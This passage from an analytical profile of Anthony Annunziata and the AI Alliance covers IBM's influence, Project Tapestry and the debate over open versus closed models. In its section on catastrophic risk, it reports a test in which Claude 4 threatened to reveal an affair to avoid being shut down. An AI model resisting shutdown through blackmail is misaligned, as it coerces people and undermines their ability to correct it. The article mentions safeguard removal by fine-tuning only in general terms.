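It is unclear whether Annunziata still holds either office. In August the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed him as chairman of the charity's board and as the only person on the association's board. By late November he was on neither list, and the AI Alliance had apparently not announced that he had left. Removing him would have left the association's list empty, so a website fault could explain the change, but he may well have stepped down.

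### What the Alliance has produced

Much of the Alliance's early work was on data. Its Open Trusted Data Initiative set out to collect datasets that developers could safely use to train and tune models. A developer who downloads a dataset often can't tell where the text came from, who owns it or whether it contains personal information. In his 2024 slides, Annunziata proposed that volunteers and companies check and document the data together. The slides don't give the number of datasets that passed such checks, which would be the obvious measure of success.

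In 2025 and 2026 the Alliance shifted its emphasis to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. It published guides to building them, and in April 2026 its *Blogs* page introduced CUBE, a project on agent benchmarks. Such benchmarks are difficult to share because each test needs its own working environment, such as a website or a set of files, and researchers have to connect their agent to every one separately. CUBE aims to package a benchmark once so that others can reuse it. Work of this kind is useful, but no single company has much reason to pay for it.

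The AI Alliance (2026) announced its most ambitious project, Project Tapestry, on 8 April 2026. The project aims to let organisations in different countries train a large open model together without handing over their data. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the updated weights, the parameters that training has changed. Project Tapestry merges these weights into a shared model, which each site then trains further. Any partner can adapt the shared model and keep control of its own version.

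The first trials, across four sites in India, Australia and the United States, finished on 1 September 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports that training worked without moving any data between sites and continued when one site lost its connection. With the same total training, merging half as often made the result about a third worse. Unequal computing power was also a problem. The Indian site finished its data first, after merging only a couple of updates from its Australian partner, so it learned little from the exchange.

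Another experiment tested whether extra training on material from a particular culture would give a model that culture's values. The training changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. To its credit, the AI Alliance published the result under the heading "What didn't work". The result matters because models that reflect local values are one of the main things Tapestry offers governments.

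These trials are a long way from producing a model that could compete with the leading ones. The plan is to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and to attempt a frontier-scale one from summer 2027 if the project has enough computing power, data and money.

### IBM's influence

In August 2026 an IBM director chaired the charity and was the only listed board member of a trade association that argues for open AI before Congress. IBM has a commercial interest in what Congress decides, because rules restricting open models would affect Granite and much of Red Hat's AI business. This is not necessarily improper, since trade associations exist to represent companies' interests and company executives normally sit on their boards.

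The charity is the harder case, because it is supposed to serve the public. Its stated aim on the Leadership page is to speed up the use of specialised AI agents "in real-world enterprise environments". This is close to IBM's business, which Krishna summed up to SiliconANGLE as "We help put AI into the enterprise." IBM also gives the Alliance practical help. The Alliance's lead for Europe works from IBM Research in Zurich, and the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* describes a gathering at IBM's offices in New York. Such help is valuable to a young nonprofit, but it would make the Alliance reluctant to take a position that hurt IBM.

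There are some safeguards. In August 2026 the other five people on the charity's board came from outside IBM, so Annunziata could not have won a vote alone. A steering committee with representatives of 20 member organisations oversees the projects, and members can keep control of projects they bring in. The AI Alliance says that the trade association acts independently, but this is hard to accept fully when the two organisations had the same IBM executive on their boards and still share staff and a fundraising campaign. Neither Annunziata nor the Alliance appears to have directly answered the concern about his two roles. A published rule on when directors must withdraw from a decision would partly address it.

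A stronger safeguard would be to put the AI Alliance under a neutral host. IBM joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for AI security tools, at its launch in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026). Less than two months later, that coalition moved to such a host, the Linux Foundation, which runs open-source projects on behalf of many companies. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) presents the move in the context of concerns about a consortium directed largely by one company.

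IBM and its partners made a similar choice with llm-d, which the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs. The AI Alliance instead set up its own nonprofits, with IBM and Meta as co-chairs, although the Linux Foundation was a founding member and its executive director, Jim Zemlin, had offered at the launch to provide "a neutral home for essential elements of the AI ecosystem". If Annunziata has now left, the charity's listed board has nobody from either company.

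## His case for open-source AI and the evidence since

In September 2024, Annunziata made his case for open AI in a talk at The AI Conference. His slides listed five early predictions about open-source AI, each with a verdict of one or two words.

| Early prediction | His verdict in 2024 | How the verdict looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open AI will lag behind proprietary systems in capability | No | Wrong as stated, though the lag is only months |
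| Open AI is dangerous and closed models are safe | No | Right that closed models are not simply safe; leaves open whether release adds danger |
| Open models will catalyse broad innovation | Yes | Right |
| Enterprises will prefer open AI | "Many do..." | Many use it; a preference is unproven |
| Enterprises will wait for technology, law and policy to settle | No | Mostly right |

Annunziata cited the same sources for all five verdicts, including reports from the investor Andreessen Horowitz and the software vendors Snowflake and Databricks, Meta's announcement of its Llama 3.1 model, about 1,900 IBM customer engagements, and feedback from members of the AI Alliance. Most of these sources had something to gain from the spread of AI, and several from open-source AI in particular. They are a reasonable guide to what companies were doing in 2024, but none is an independent assessment of safety.

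The prediction about innovation is the easiest to judge. In a 2025 post, the AI Alliance counted tens of thousands of community-made variants of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Annunziata gave his own examples in June 2025 on IBM's podcast Mixture of Experts. According to the transcript in Learning Library's *NY Tech Week*, he had recently been in Hanoi, where start-ups were adapting open models to the local language and business conditions. He also said that many African start-ups build for mobile phones and can't depend on a large model in a distant data centre.

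### What he means by "open"

In his slides, Annunziata described developers as converging on a "minimum essentials" definition of an open-weight model that covered the network's architecture, its trained weights and documentation. He expected a definition of a complete open-source AI system to take longer, because developers, researchers, governments and regulators would all influence it.

The argument over Llama 2 at the AI Alliance's launch had shown that "open source" needed a definition for AI. On the 2025 podcast, Annunziata said agreement was slow because a trained model is partly like data and partly like software, but has capabilities that neither has alone. Software took decades to get a rigorous definition of open source, and he thought AI would eventually get one too. Until then, he wanted people to concentrate on the practical reasons for openness, such as being able to understand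 and adapt a model.

The Alliance's working definition, which is unsigned, is close to his. It adds a permissive licence and the code that runs the model.

Neither version requires the training data. This suits developers who can't or won't publish their data, but it weakens one of Annunziata's arguments. In December 2024 TechRadar reported his hope that open models such as Granite would help companies that were worried about governance, privacy and trust. One reason for trust mentioned in the article is that a model's training data can be inspected, which isn't possible with a model that meets only the minimum. Granite seems to do much better than the minimum. Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, writes in *Open Source Wins* that a Stanford transparency index gave IBM 95%, 23 points ahead of second place. The trust argument is therefore stronger for Granite than for open-weight models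 in general.

Annunziata also named data, evaluation and domain expertise as unsolved problems. His answer to the data problem was the Open Trusted Data Initiative, and his answer to the lack of domain expertise was InstructLab. Evaluation is difficult because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. For example, a model that fails on 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of passing 50 tests (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), so passing them all is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software. Closed models have the same problems, but fewer outsiders can help solve them.

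### Have open models caught up?

On the slide, Annunziata rejected the prediction that open models would lag. He was more careful in his written summary of the talk, where he described them as "approaching parity with proprietary systems", which means they still lagged.

His best evidence came four months later, when Goldman (2025) reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a free model that rivalled leading closed ones such as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said it had spent far less and needed far fewer Nvidia chips. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 in September 2024, so the open model was about four months behind. Vickery (2025) wrote in *Open Source Generative AI*, a report for the investment firm Activant Capital, that closed models lead the benchmarks but open ones typically match them within six months.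 In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

In November 2024, on Learning Library's podcast *Will Million‑GPU Clusters Arrive?*, Annunziata had given a reason to expect the gap to stay small. He said AI researchers had found a method that worked, making models bigger, and had pushed it as hard as they could. As the returns fell, he expected more progress to come from new architectures and new ways of building AI systems, which universities and the open community could contribute to without enormous computing power. DeepSeek's result fits this argument well, since it relied less on having large numbers of chips.

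Kate Soule, an IBM colleague who worked on Granite, made a good counterargument in the same discussion. She said a company with its own very large model has a "huge competitive advantage", because it can use that model to train the smaller ones that customers buy. It can also keep its best model private, in which case comparing released products understates its lead.

A lag of a few months matters more to some buyers than to others. An insurer that wants to sort claims can probably use last year's model, but a bank defending its network against attackers who have the newest models may not be able to wait.

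The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, and Cox notes that the United States doesn't trust models from China. An American agency that rules them out has to choose from weaker open models, so for that agency the gap is wider than the headline figure. American supporters of openness use this to argue for American open models. The Trump administration endorsed open-source AI as a national priority in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *The strategic shift toward open-source AI*. A year later, IBM was among about 25 organisations backing a statement that American leadership in AI depends on open-weight models (noze, *Open weights and American AI leadership*).

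Annunziata's "No" was literally wrong, but he was right to reject the view that open models would drop out of contention. The size of the gap is less certain, because Vickery's estimate of six months is an investor's rule of thumb. An independent evaluator could measure it by giving the best open and closed models the same unpublished tests, with the same budget, every few months. The results would show how many months behind the open models are and whether the gap is shrinking.

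### Does openness make AI safer?

The prediction about safety combines two claims, that open AI is dangerous and that closed AI is safe. Anyone who doubts either claim can reject the combination, and few people think closed models are simply safe. Annunziata doesn't appear to have publicly answered the harder question of whether publishing a model's weights makes it more dangerous than keeping them private.

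Others have argued that openness helps. Sarah Amos of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, a fellow guest on the 2025 podcast, said users of a closed model have to take the developer's word about its safety, while with an open one "the whole world is a tester". Curioni, the head of IBM Research Europe, similarly argues in *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone* that outside experts with access to a model can find and deal with problems faster, though he doesn't want all AI to be open.

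*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that safety rules could concentrate control of AI in a few hands and shut out many people who could help identify and counter threats. It favours regulating high-risk uses of AI. In July 2026 the 37 companies in the Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance made a similar argument about cybersecurity. They said that defenders can study and adapt open models, and that open models avoid a single point of failure (Defense One, 2026).

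The case against open release is that the developer gives up control of the model. While a model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix faults for everyone at once. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall it. People who have the weights can also train the model further, which can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order named the removal of safeguards as a substantial security risk of open weights, but also recognised substantial benefits to innovation.

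O'Brien also quotes several critics. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, worried that people could use even the models of 2023 for election disinformation. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was concerned about a future system capable enough to set up its own biological laboratory. He admitted that OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay closed. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, thought commercial motives explained much of the alarm, which he called "a classic regulatory capture approach".

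Both sides have a point, because they are mostly discussing different risks. Outside testing works well when users want the model to be safe. If researchers find that an open model gives biased answers about loans, a bank will want the corrected version. Testing works much less well against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old version or strip the safeguards from the new one. The comparison with open-source software fails here, since people normally install a security patch to protect themselves.

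As open models become more capable, the safety problem also gets harder. If they match closed models within six months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be freely available, without safeguards, six months later. Governments and companies would have only that long to prepare.

The US Commerce Department studied the question for Biden's order. Its 2024 report, which the AI Alliance welcomed, recommended monitoring open weights for risks but not restricting them for the time being. That recommendation was based on the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

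Controlled trials of dangerous tasks would provide better evidence. One group would use an open model with its safeguards removed, another would use a closed model with its safeguards in place, and a third would use only internet search. If the first group did no better than the others, the case for restricting open models would be much weaker. Researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improved.

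### Catastrophic risk, alignment and the law

Annunziata has said little in public about catastrophic risk. He came closest to discussing it on the June 2025 podcast, when the host, Tim Hwang, asked about a test of Anthropic's Claude 4. The model had access to emails suggesting that the person about to shut it down was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. Asked whether people should worry, Annunziata said "a little bit" but "not too much".

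He attributed the behaviour to training on human writing, which probably includes film scripts about machines that resist being switched off. He was pleased that alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, had kept such behaviour fairly rare. "It's not magic," he said of the technology, and he thought treating it as a new form of life distracted people from problems that engineers could test for and solve.

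This plausibly explains where the behaviour comes from, but it gives little reason to worry less. Hwang agreed that the model had no hidden mind plotting to take over, but pointed out that a carelessly built system could still do harm. A model that has learned blackmail from a film script can send a real threat if someone gives it an email account.

He was also sceptical about future AI, saying in November 2024 that AI with human-like general intelligence was "a very long way off". He also rejected the idea that an agent could soon pursue a goal across many different systems without supervision, because errors would build up from step to step. His reasoning holds if errors are common and the agent can't correct them. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. But by late 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks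 that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he underestimated how quickly they would become reliable, at least in software.

This scepticism may explain why he is relaxed about open release. Sutskever's concern about very powerful systems seems less urgent to someone who thinks they are far away. Annunziata hasn't made that argument himself, though.

He also does not appear to have taken a public position on any specific law. On 24 September 2024, when Annunziata was co-chair of its steering committee, the AI Alliance issued a statement on the possible veto of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The Alliance has also warned regulators against defining open-source AI too narrowly. These were the organisation's positions, and he may or may not fully share them.

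### Do companies prefer open models?

The prediction that enterprises would wait for technology, law and policy to settle has mostly proved wrong, as Annunziata said. On the June 2025 podcast, Hwang cited a Linux Foundation report in which 63% of companies were using an open model, though the law was far from settled. But TechRadar's article on Annunziata's case for open AI mentions research in which British businesses had cancelled AI projects over data governance and regulation. In his summary of the 2024 talk, Annunziata acknowledged that companies often struggled to get from a trial to everyday use.

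It is harder to say whether they prefer open models. The same Linux Foundation report found that 89% of organisations had some open-source component in their AI systems. Annunziata played this figure down, pointing out that the operating system Linux and the AI programming library PyTorch are both open source, so almost everyone would qualify. He thought the 63% was more meaningful, and a healthy sign of growth.

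Even the 63% figure doesn't measure preference, because it includes companies that use one small open model to sort email and a closed model for everything else. The Linux Foundation is also a founding member of the AI Alliance and has an interest in the result. The Alliance's own figures, such as a billion downloads of Llama, have a similar weakness, because many people download a model without using it.

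Cost is the best reason to expect more companies to choose open models. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) saw them gaining ground among companies that don't need the most advanced models or don't want to pay for them.

IBM's own deals count against his case. It partnered with Anthropic in October 2025, according to Mixture of Experts' *IBM partners with Anthropic, plus OpenAI drops AgentKit* (2025). In August 2026, less than three weeks after the statement in favour of open weights, it announced its agreement with OpenAI. According to Greiner's *IBM partners with OpenAI to drive enterprise AI deployment* (2026), IBM will build OpenAI's models, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex into the platform that its consultants use. It will also set up a dedicated OpenAI practice, certify thousands of consultants and engineers, and expand the two companies' work on cybersecurity.

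Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Greiner that such deals were "becoming table stakes" for large consulting firms. He thinks companies will choose a consulting firm that works with the AI supplier they already want. If he is right, IBM made the agreement because many of its clients want OpenAI's models and Granite alone would not have kept those clients.

This counts against the claim that businesses prefer open AI, but it fits what Annunziata said in June 2025. He called the contest between open and closed models "more nuanced" than one side winning, and predicted that some companies would use proprietary services alongside open models. He also expected most of the profit to come from the layers above the models, such as applications. IBM can sell software and consulting for use with either open or closed models.

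A survey of spending at a random sample of companies would settle the matter better than another count of users. It would measure how much of their everyday AI work runs on open models and how much they pay for open and closed models. It should also record why they chose each, because a company that picks an open model only for its price may switch when closed models get cheaper. The 1,900 customer engagements behind Annunziata's "Many do..." might contain some of this information, but his slides don't give the share that chose open models.
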